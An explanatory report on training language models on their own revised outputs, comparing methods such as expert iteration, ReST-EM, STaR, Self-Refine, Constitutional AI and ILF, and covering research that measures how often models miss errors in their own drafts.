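# Does training a language model on its own revised outputs compound or correct its blind spots?

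## What does it mean to train on revised outputs, and what is a blind spot?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further for particular uses, partly on text that the model itself produced. In a revise-and-train loop, the model drafts an answer, a person or a program improves or discards the draft, and the developers train the model on what remains. The updated model then drafts again, and each full pass through these steps is called a round.

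Training a model on its own revised outputs is appealing partly because expert-written text is scarce and expensive, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Human feedback may also carry too little information to improve a model that is already near expert level. In their account, each round builds on the results of earlier ones, so gains accumulate. Errors can accumulate the same way. If a wrong answer slips through, the model is trained on it, and the next round starts from that model.

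### Sampling, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same request can therefore produce different answers, so it makes more sense to ask how often a model makes a given mistake than whether it does.

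Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a target response. For a prompt *t* and a target *x*, the procedure adjusts the model's weights so as to lower the quantity

−log π(*x* | *t*),

where π(*x* | *t*) is the probability that the model assigns to *x* after reading *t*. Lowering it makes the target more likely. The correctness of *x* appears nowhere in the expression. A wrong target pulls on the weights just as a right one does, and everything therefore depends on how the developers choose their targets.

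In distillation, a student model trains on targets written by a teacher model. The teacher is often a large model and the student a small one, but they can also be the same model if it has some advantage when it writes the targets, such as several attempts or a comment on its first try. After training, the student should be able to produce without that advantage what it previously produced only with it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, covers distillation alongside rejection sampling, in which developers sample many answers from a model and fine-tune on the best-scoring ones.

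### The loop, worked through on one small program

The loop has four steps: drafting, revising, selecting and training. Methods such as expert iteration, STaR and imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) carry out these steps differently. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers that introduced ILF, includes a programming task small enough to follow through all four steps.

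The request is for a Python function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. It includes one example, in which the function should return 37 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7.

The model's draft program sorts the list and adds the first three entries. On the example this gives 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, which is correct. On the list 5, 0, 3, −2, 8 it gives −2 + 0 + 3 = 1, but the right answer is 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. The program doesn't exclude numbers that aren't positive, and the example doesn't reveal this error because all its numbers are positive.

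**Revise.** A model or a person rewrites the draft, with or without comments on what is wrong with it.

In the selection step, a checker decides which outputs to keep. The checker may be the model itself, another model, a test, an answer key or a person. An outside signal is any information about correctness that does not come from the model being trained.

**Train.** The developers fine-tune the model on pairs of request and surviving program.

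Suppose first that the only check is the example in the request. The model rereads its draft, runs through the example, gets 37 and finds nothing to repair, though it may tidy the variable names. The checker runs the same example and accepts the program. This is a false accept, a wrong output that the checker passes as right. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to sort and add the first three entries whenever this request appears, in effect treating "lowest positive" as "lowest". If the model writes the same program in the next round, it will pass the same example again.

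In the paper's example, a person reads the draft, explains that the code finds the smallest three numbers of any sign, and adds, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." A second model receives the request, the draft and this comment, and writes a program that first discards every number not greater than zero, then sorts and adds as before. If the new program passes all the task's tests, it goes into the training set. The first model then trains on only the request and the repaired program, without the draft or the comment, so it learns to include the missing line without anyone prompting it.

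The tests provided an outside signal in addition to the comment. Each task in the collection came with three tests, one of which was shown in the request, and Chen and colleagues sought comments only on programs that did not pass all three. Since the draft passes the visible test, it must have failed at least one of the two hidden tests. The tests could show that the program was wrong, but they could not supply a better one. The researchers used only tasks for which none of thirty samples from the model passed, so selecting among the samples would have left no program to keep. The comment helped produce a program that the model had not found by itself.

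Outside signals also have limits. When a list has only two positive numbers, the repaired program adds them without reporting a problem. Neither the request nor the person's comment specifies whether that is acceptable.

The same four steps apply to outputs that no program can run. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model summarise Reddit posts. A person described the most important shortcoming of each summary, the model wrote five revisions, and a model chose the revision that best addressed the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned on the chosen summaries. The procedure is meant to be repeated with the updated model, but their comparison of training methods used a single round.

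Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for loops that run without continuing human annotation, which excludes loops like these, where a person comments in every round. Their definition does allow teacher models and automated checks, so readers can tell little from the label "self-improving" about how much outside signal a loop receives.

### Two kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of error that a model makes and does not catch when it checks its own work. A single arithmetic slip hardly counts, but a tendency to skip qualifiers such as "positive" does, because it can recur across many tasks and training can strengthen it.

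A model might fail to flag its own error even though it is able to recognise it, or it may lack the knowledge to recognise it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls the first activation failure and the second knowledge deficiency. To separate them, Tsui plants the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model replies to, and keeps everything else the same. In the simplest illustration, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model ended its turn without a correction when the 3 was in its own answer, but when the 3 came from the user, it objected and gave the answer as 2, which shows that it had the knowledge to correct the error.

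Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and from 20% of the same errors in its own text has a gap of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A gap of zero means that attribution makes no difference. Most of the fourteen open models that Tsui tested showed a significant gap.

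The sorting program could belong to either kind. The request included the word "positive", so the model had the relevant instruction. If it were shown the program as a colleague's work, it might immediately point out that negative numbers will spoil the sum. In that case, changing how the loop presents drafts for review could recover the missing information. But a model that thinks zero is a positive number will approve a program that lets zeros through, no matter who it is told wrote it. The correction then has to come from a test, a person or some other source that is correct about zero.

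Blind spots are harder to distinguish from missing knowledge when errors arise naturally. Tsui planted errors so that the same error could be tested in the model's own output and in a user's message. If a model catches one of its own natural mistakes when it appears in a user's message, it evidently had the knowledge to correct it. If it misses the mistake there too, it may lack that knowledge or may have it and fail to apply it.

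### How to tell compounding from correction

Tsui's gap describes a single model at a single moment. Following errors through a loop requires knowing how many there are and how many the checker accepts. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, use two quantities for this. The error rate *q* is the share of all the model's outputs that are wrong, and the blind-spot rate β is the share of those wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Their product, *q*β, is the unseen error, which is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. The checker detects the remaining error, *q*(1 − β).

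False accepts of this sort occur naturally. When Chen and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, to comment on programs that had failed their tests, it sometimes replied "The code is correct" or "Great job!". In 14% of a sample of fifty comments, the model found nothing that needed feedback.

Unseen error compounds if *q*β rises from round to round, persists if *q*β stays level, and is being corrected if *q*β falls. Reports of *q*β also need to include the blind-spot rate β, because it gives the share of the remaining error that is unseen.

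Made-up numbers for the sorting task show how total error can fall while one kind of error becomes more common. Suppose a somewhat better model writes 100 drafts, of which 25 are right, 60 take the flawed shortcut of sorting and adding without discarding anything, and 15 fail even the visible example. A checker that runs only that example rejects the 15 and keeps the other 85. If fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the kept mixture exactly, 29% of its drafts in the next round are right, up from 25%, but 71% take the flawed shortcut, up from 60%, and the shortcut accounts for all the remaining errors.

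Unseen error can also shrink while its share of total error grows. Rajput and colleagues simulated a loop with a small classifier in place of the language model. In each of eight rounds, the classifier trained only on cases where the checker had rejected its answer, using the true answers. Total error fell by about a third and unseen error by about a quarter, so unseen error made up more of what remained.

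| | Total error (*q*) | Unseen error (*q*β) | Unseen share of errors (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sorting drafts, before | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Made-up sorting drafts, after one round | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Simulation by Rajput and colleagues, before | 43.8% | 33.4% | 76% |
| Simulation by Rajput and colleagues, after eight rounds | 30.4% | 24.9% | 82% |

A rising β therefore doesn't prove compounding, since β can also rise when the loop has only removed the easier errors. The sorting drafts show that *q* can fall without correction. The simulation illustrates the arithmetic but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. When Rajput and colleagues ran their loop on real language models, training made the models worse.

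β depends on both the model and its checker, so changing the checker between rounds would shift β even if the model did not change. Rajput and colleagues therefore kept the checker's model, prompt and settings fixed. β is also calculated only from wrong outputs, so its margin of error widens as the model improves and produces fewer of them. A test on the training tasks cannot show whether a habit has spread to other tasks. For the sorting program, one would need new requests with other qualifiers, such as "even" or "distinct", to see whether the model has begun to skip those too.

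The checker's own reports can't replace these measurements. In the sorting case, it would accept every draft after one round and report no errors, even with 71% of them wrong. In the simulation, its estimate of the error in the delivered answers stayed near 5%, while the true figure at the end was about 25%. Rajput and colleagues could see the difference because they used tasks with an answer key and kept the key from the checker. An answer key is hard to produce for work such as code review or checking long factual texts, so β is hard to measure there.

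## How do the main methods work, and what do they take from outside the model?

Where an answer key exists, a loop can use it to decide what to train on. Other loops rely on the rules of a game, tests, a written list of principles or a person's comments. What a loop takes from outside the model, and at which step, limits which errors it can remove. Researchers introduced the four main families of methods between 2017 and 2023, and many loops from 2025 and 2026 recombine their steps.

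### Expert iteration in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) divides learning to play a game into planning and generalising. A slow tree search, the expert, plans by trying out many possible continuations from a given position and comparing how they turn out. A fast neural network, the apprentice, generalises by learning to predict the search's choice from the position alone.

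Each round begins with the network playing against itself to produce a set of positions. In these positions, the search finds moves that are usually better than the ones the network would have played, and the researchers train the network to predict them. In the next round, the improved network guides the search towards promising continuations, which makes the search stronger too.

The test game was Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The program started without any human games and learned to beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by alternating between search and imitation in the same way.

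The only outside signal in this loop is the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner of a finished game. If the network regularly overlooks a certain threat, the search can play the line to its end, find that it loses, and choose another move, which the network then learns. A short search may also miss the threat, especially if the network directs it toward other moves, and then the network trains on a mistaken move. But the loop never records a lost game as a win, so a longer search or a later defeat can still expose the mistake.

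### ReST-EM, a version for language models

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, replaced the tree search with repeated sampling and the rules of the game with an answer key or a set of tests. They call the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting a model to it. A round runs as follows:

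1. The model writes many solutions to each training problem: 32 for each problem in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, or 64 for each task in APPS, a collection of programming tasks.
2. The checker gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key, or if the program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The researchers keep at most ten accepted solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't crowd out hard ones.
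4. They fine-tune the original model on these solutions, and the resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

On mathematics this is outcome filtering: the checker accepts every solution whose final answer is right, whatever its reasoning.

Leaving aside the cap of ten, a solution *y* to a problem *x* appears in the filtered set with probability

*q*(*y* | *x*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) π(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*x*),

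where *r* is the reward, π(*y* | *x*) is the model's own probability of writing *y*, and *P*(*x*) is the total probability that it writes an accepted solution. If the model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, each accepted solution is twenty times as common in the filtered set as in the model's raw output. Rejected solutions disappear. A correct solution that the model never writes stays at zero, because the formula can only rescale what π already contains.

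Keeping only solutions that match an answer key leaves many problems out of the training data. In one comparison on MATH, only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems had an accepted solution. The key identified every error on the rest, but the model could improve on them only through what it learned from other problems.

Repeating the loop helped somewhat on MATH. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, scored 41.9% on the test problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while the score on the training tasks kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfit, adapting too closely to the 2,342 training tasks.

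The same outside signal drives reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps sampling from the latest version of the model as it trains. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, an introduction to recent self-training methods, describe one such algorithm, GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the score

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

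If two of eight answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas ReST-EM only discards the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every answer's reward equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore has the same difficulty as ReST-EM with problems that the model never solves.

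### STaR and the answer as a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this difficulty in *STaR*, a year before ReST-EM. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model to write a rationale, or short step-by-step reasoning, before it answers. The method requires many questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked rationales to use as examples in the prompt.

The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and the researchers keep the rationales that end in the right answer. For each question the model gets wrong, they add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads to it, a step they call rationalization. If the model now reaches the right answer, they keep this rationale too but delete the hint. They fine-tune the original model on both sets of rationales, then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model until performance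 levels off.

One example is the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", with options that include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart. The hint marks the grocery cart as correct. The model's rationale is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that the cart makes the most sense. In the training set, this rationale follows the question without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

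GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, improved from 36.6% to 68.8% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, without rationalization and to 72.5% with it. The hints also seem to have helped the model answer more questions unaided. Without rationalization, the final training set covered 69.7% of the training questions. With it, the model solved 78.2% unaided and another 8.5% with the hint. On grade-school word problems, the hint added only 0.5% of the training problems; a small model often cannot work out how to reach an answer even when it can see it.

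A filter adds one piece of information per attempt, whether the answer is right, while a hint adds the answer itself. But the hint makes the filter less informative. A model that can read the answer may copy it and attach faulty reasoning, and the solution will still pass because its final answer matches the key.

To reach harder problems, Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints, because they found that making sampling more random produced more lucky guesses and worse models. Singh and colleagues preferred sampling after preliminary experiments in which hints produced many more lucky guesses. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement, since a stronger model should reach more of its right answers by sound reasoning.

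A checker that verified the reasoning itself would avoid this choice. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier research that applied expert iteration to proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check a whole proof. They note that many fields don't meet the conditions for this approach.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the solutions that STaR discards. It trains a second model as a checker on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, with the answer key or tests supplying the labels. For a new problem, the first model writes many candidate solutions and the checker picks one. This raised accuracy on mathematics and programming by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier self-improvement and checking methods. The checker can therefore apply what it learned from the key to problems that have no key, although it may make mistakes there that a key would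 not.

V-STaR also keeps the accepted solutions from every round, so a false accept stays in the training data even if the model has stopped making that error. ReST-EM and STaR build a new training set in each round and fine-tune the original model on it, so a false accept from an earlier round stays in the data only if the model writes it again and the checker accepts it again.

Rationalization has a close relative in on-policy self-distillation, the main subject of the overview by Cui and colleagues. Self-distillation is distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, here the right answer or a verified solution. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently stands. The model answers a question without help and, acting as its own teacher, rereads that attempt with the solution *y\** in its prompt. At every token, training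 reduces the gap between the two sets of predictions:

Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *y\**, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the attempt written before token *t*.

In STaR, the model writes a new solution using the hint, and training discards its failed attempt. In on-policy self-distillation, the predictions the model makes with the answer are applied to the failed attempt, so they can correct it near the token where it went wrong. The method relies on the model being better at judging an attempt with the answer than at writing one without it. However, a student that imitates a teacher who has seen the answer may copy the teacher's confidence without gaining the teacher's knowledge. Cui and colleagues cite an analysis in which a well-informed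 teacher suppressed the student's expressions of uncertainty, and performance fell on problems unlike those in training.

### Turning self-refined text into training data

An answer key shows only whether an answer is right, while a written critique can also explain what to change, and a model can write one about its own draft. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step. The model sees the request and the draft when it writes feedback, and all the earlier drafts and feedback when it revises. It repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback indicates that the work is finished or it reaches a limit, set at four repetitions in the experiments.

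In one example, the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N*. The draft adds them one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the program could use the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 instead, and the revision uses it.

Self-Refine doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts the next request with the same tendencies. To turn the cycle into a revise-and-train loop, developers fine-tune the model on each request and its final revision, leaving out the drafts and feedback.

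This kind of distillation can only pass on improvements that the cycle finds. On dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first drafts in 74.6% of cases. On mathematics, refinement raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to errors that the models failed to notice. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

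The supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, does train on such revisions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) start with a model that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. They give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply, then ask it to criticise that reply according to a written principle and rewrite it accordingly. The model revises its reply four times, each time guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen.

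In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app. The model then writes a critique, noting that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises its reply to advise against the plan.

The researchers applied this procedure to 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model that hadn't been trained for helpfulness on the revisions from all four steps. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in the helpful model's ordinary answers to other requests. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful model, but more harmful than a model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. In a second stage, they trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a model to compare pairs of replies.

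The procedure includes no step that selects the better revisions. In samples from the largest model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the instruction to remove harmful content, and little from the critique. How much the critique matters depends on the task, though. When Madaan and colleagues removed the feedback step from the task of reversing a review's sentiment, the score fell from 43.2 to zero.

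People supplied the principles, many of the prompts and the example critiques, and the starting model had already been shaped by human feedback. None of these inputs shows whether a particular reply is right. The principles direct the model to look for harm, but the model judges whether a draft contains any. The wifi revision adds that hacking could lead to legal trouble, and no step was designed to catch that claim if it was false.

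*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes RISE, a method that trains a model to revise its own answers. The model attempts a problem, then receives a fixed prompt to reconsider and correct its answer. It writes several revisions, and RISE uses an answer key to pick the best one. In a variant, a stronger model supplies the improved answer. The earlier attempts stay in the prompt during training, so the model learns how to revise as well as what to answer. On grade-school word problems, RISE improved Llama 3 8B by 8.2% and Mistral 7B by 6.6% using only the models' own data.

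More recent methods vary the information the reviser receives. Cui and colleagues describe SD-Zero, in which one model writes a draft, learns only whether it was right, and then revises it. GATES samples several solutions from the model acting as tutor and trains on what they agree on, rather than assuming that the tutor is correct.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

In ILF the critique comes from a person, as in the sorting example. In symbols, the algorithm that Scheurer and colleagues set out for summaries runs as follows:

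1. For each document *c*, the model πθ writes a draft summary *x*₀.
2. A person reads the document and the draft and writes feedback *f*.
3. A refining model πψ writes several revisions that take the feedback into account.
4. A scoring function *R* selects the best revision, *x*₁.
5. The researchers fine-tune πθ on the pairs of document and selected revision, then repeat the process with new documents.

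The first three steps define a proposal distribution, the probability that the procedure produces a given revision before selection:

*q*(*x*₁) = Σ πψ(*x*₁ | *x*₀, *f*) · *p*(*f* | *x*₀) · πθ(*x*₀ | *c*), summed over all *f* and *x*₀.

The factors, from right to left, are the probability of the draft, the probability of the feedback given the draft, and the probability of the revision given both. The sum is over every combination of draft and feedback that could lead to the same revision.

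To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 60% of drafts of the sorting program from the previous section take the shortcut of adding the three lowest numbers of any sign. A person notices this nine times in ten, and the refining model repairs half the programs for which it gets a correct comment. Then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27% of all drafts become repaired programs. If the model writes the feedback instead and notices the error one time in ten, only the middle factor changes, and the figure falls to 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3%.

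Scheurer and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as ILF with feedback from a model. In the formula, this changes *p*(*f* | *x*₀), the distribution of feedback given the draft. The feedback comes from the model's own assessment of its draft instead of a person's reading of the document.

The name "proposal distribution" comes from importance sampling, a way of learning about one distribution by sampling from another. Ideally, the researchers would train on summaries drawn with probability proportional to exp(β*R*), where a larger β favours high scores more strongly. They can't sample from that distribution, so they sample from *q*. In principle, each sample should receive a weight equal to its probability under the ideal distribution divided by its probability under *q*. If the procedure produced one kind of flawed summary too often, these weights would reduce its influence.

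But no one can compute *q* for a particular summary, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for every sample, reasoning that good human feedback makes all the revisions good. They also let β go to infinity, which leaves only the top-scoring revision. The procedure then reduces to fine-tuning on the best of five revisions, and it depends on *R* to exclude bad ones.

For summaries, *R* is based on a language model's answer when asked whether the revision incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question. Human judges preferred the revision with the highest score to a random one in only 56% of cases, compared with 65% for the longest revision. A revision that follows mistaken feedback can also score well, because *R* measures whether the feedback was incorporated, not whether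 it was correct.

The researchers trained the original GPT-3 on summaries that a closely related model had drafted and revised, because OpenAI's service did not allow fine-tuning of that model. The comments on the drafts therefore described the related model's errors, which may not have been exactly the same as GPT-3's.

The version for code, by Chen and colleagues, selects with the unit tests that come with each task. For a programming task *t*, the tests add two filters to the proposal distribution:

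*q*(*x*₁) = Σ πψ(*x*₁ | *t*, *x*₀, *f*) · *p*(*f* | *t*, *x*₀) · πθ(*x*₀ | *t*) · [*x*₀ fails] · [*x*₁ passes].

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The last bracket removes any revision that fails a test, however well it follows the comment. The other shows a person only the drafts that fail a test, so a wrong program that passes every test never reaches the annotator, who might have spotted the error. In the summary version, a person comments on every draft and can point out errors that no automatic check has caught.

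In the code version, the refining model also learned from people how to act on a comment, because Chen and colleagues trained it on human-written repairs of failed programs. For each task, the annotators chose a failed program that looked relatively easy to fix, which probably left more complicated errors underrepresented. Writing the feedback and the repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23 per example.

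Compilers and failed tests can supply written feedback more cheaply. Some methods put this feedback in the model's prompt and train the model to produce the corrected output without it. One is SDPO, a 2026 method in the overview by Cui and colleagues.

### The methods compared

In the table, a critique means a written comment on a draft, and the last column assumes that the outside information is itself correct.

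| Method | Who writes the critique? | Who selects the training text? | What truth enters from outside? | Which errors can the loop catch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Nobody | Tree search | The rules of the game | Bad moves whose consequences the search reaches |
| ReST-EM | Nobody | Answer key or tests | Right final answers or test results | Wrong answers and failed tests, on problems the model sometimes solves |
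| STaR | Nobody | Answer key | Right final answers, also given as hints | Wrong answers, including some on problems the model cannot solve unaided |
| On-policy self-distillation | Nobody; the model rereads its attempt with the solution in view | Nobody | Right answers or verified solutions | Steps that the model would change if it knew the solution |
| Self-Refine, distilled without a check | The model | Nobody | Nothing about the particular answer | Errors that the model notices in its own draft |
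| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | The model | Nobody | Written principles, but no verdict on the particular reply | Breaches of the principles that the model recognises |
| RISE | Nobody; a fixed prompt asks for a correction | Answer key, or a stronger model supplies the text | Right final answers | Wrong answers that a sampled revision or the stronger model puts right |
| ILF for summaries | A person | A language model | The person's comment | The main shortcoming that the person identifies, if a revision repairs it |
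| ILF for code | A person | Unit tests | Comments, test results and human-written repairs | Errors that make a test fail, if a revision repairs them |

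## Can a model find the errors in its own drafts?

When a model critiques its own drafts and no outside check follows, training can remove only the errors the model notices. Researchers can count these errors without training the model. They have it review its own answers without outside information, then score the answers from before and after the review against a key the model never sees. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, uses a prompt with instructions not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if the model can name a specific one.

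With a little prompting, models correct many of the mistakes that researchers plant in their answers, but they miss a large share of the ones they make themselves.

### Planted errors and the word "Wait"

Tsui's benchmark places the same error either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. It has three parts: 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A; 1,313 grade-school word problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake; and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui tested fourteen open models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

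The blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models corrected roughly two thirds fewer errors when the errors were in their own answers than when they were in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that Anthropic released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it corrected 99.7% of the errors in users' messages but 42.7% of the same errors in its own answers.

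Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer closed most of the gap. The table shows how often, on average, the fourteen models still reached the right answer.

| Where the error stands | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own answer, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

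Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%. "Wait" doesn't tell the model where the error is or give it any missing facts, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui also got models to correct errors without changing the text. For two small models, Tsui compared the activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) at the end of the error in the two conditions, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average while Llama 3.1 8B processed its own errors raised its recovery rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random set of numbers of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly shifts the activations in this direction, so the two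 interventions seem to work differently.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common fine-tuning collections, the median example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though the test problems were mathematical and over 98% of the examples were not. On the word problems, the model's recovery from its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its recovery from users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the narrowing of the gap between the two rates.

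If this explanation is right, some revise-and-train loops may reinforce the blind spot, though Tsui did not test any such loop. Distilled Self-Refine, Constitutional AI and ILF all delete the draft and train the model on a clean final version, so the model gets no practice at noticing and correcting a mistake partway through a text. RISE avoids this by keeping the earlier attempts in the prompt.

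Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and some have a negative one, so they recover from their own errors more often than from a user's. In the latest version of the paper, Tsui credits this partly to training on text that contains errors and corrections. Reinforcement learning against an answer key can produce such text, because it rewards a right final answer even when the model made mistakes along the way. Ordinary fine-tuning on 600,000 reasoning examples also shrank the blind spots of two Llama models, by 84.1% on average.

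Such training also doesn't remove the blind spot everywhere. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of its planted errors with the reasoning phase and from 4.5% without it. Adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate without reasoning to 79.3%.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and describe its growth over a text of *T* tokens by a product of matrices,

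*F* = *J*₁*J*₂ … *J*ₜ, with *t* = *T*,

where each *J* describes how one step changes the disturbance. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of *F*. If *F* is applied again and again, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1, and some grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

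The two claims are inconsistent. Where ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work. To account for the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, a value at which their theorem rules out a blind spot. They also treat a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as an internal disturbance, but in Tsui's test both are fixed text with different speaker labels.

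Petrova and Vejsiu's data raise further doubts. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, falling to 6.9% when "Wait" is added. These figures match Tsui's averages for fourteen models, but the four text models in another of Petrova and Vejsiu's tables average about 36%. For now, Tsui's fine-tuning experiment is much better evidence about the cause of the blind spot.

### Errors that the model makes itself

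Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own, because the gap in knowledge that caused an error may also keep the model from recognising it.

Tsui collected wrong answers that three small models had written and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. Qwen2.5-7B caught 6.4% of its own errors in a set of mathematics problems, and 12.5% without the two olympiad-level sources. It had previously recovered from 89.5% of the planted errors in users' word problems and 57.6% of the real errors in the harder collection.

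Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% range as a lower bound on the share of the models' own errors that they had the knowledge to correct. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing a draft in a fresh session, where the model receives it as outside text, as the planted-error results suggest. It hypothesizes that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, though the study did not measure the blind spot directly. Changing the speaker alone would have recovered at most about one in ten of Tsui's natural errors.

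Checking answers in a separate prompt also missed many errors in an experiment from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. When asked in a new prompt whether each answer was correct, it accepted 57.8% of them. The wrong answers it accepted made up 38.2% of all 500 answers. This share is the unseen error *q*β from the first section. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, the blind-spot rate β was about 50%.

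When Tu and colleagues also let the model read the reasoning behind each answer, the unseen error rose to 65.8% and the blind-spot rate to about 86%. Reasoning can remain coherent after an early mistake. In one case, Qwen3-8B assigned a Green Day song to the wrong album and then misidentified the girl in its music video. Weaker judges tended to accept its reasoning.

On grade-school mathematics, the same change raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's verdicts and the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%, mainly because the model stopped rejecting right answers when it could read the reasoning. But it also accepted 26 of its 30 wrong answers, up from 12. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would choose the version that lets more than twice as many errors into the training data.

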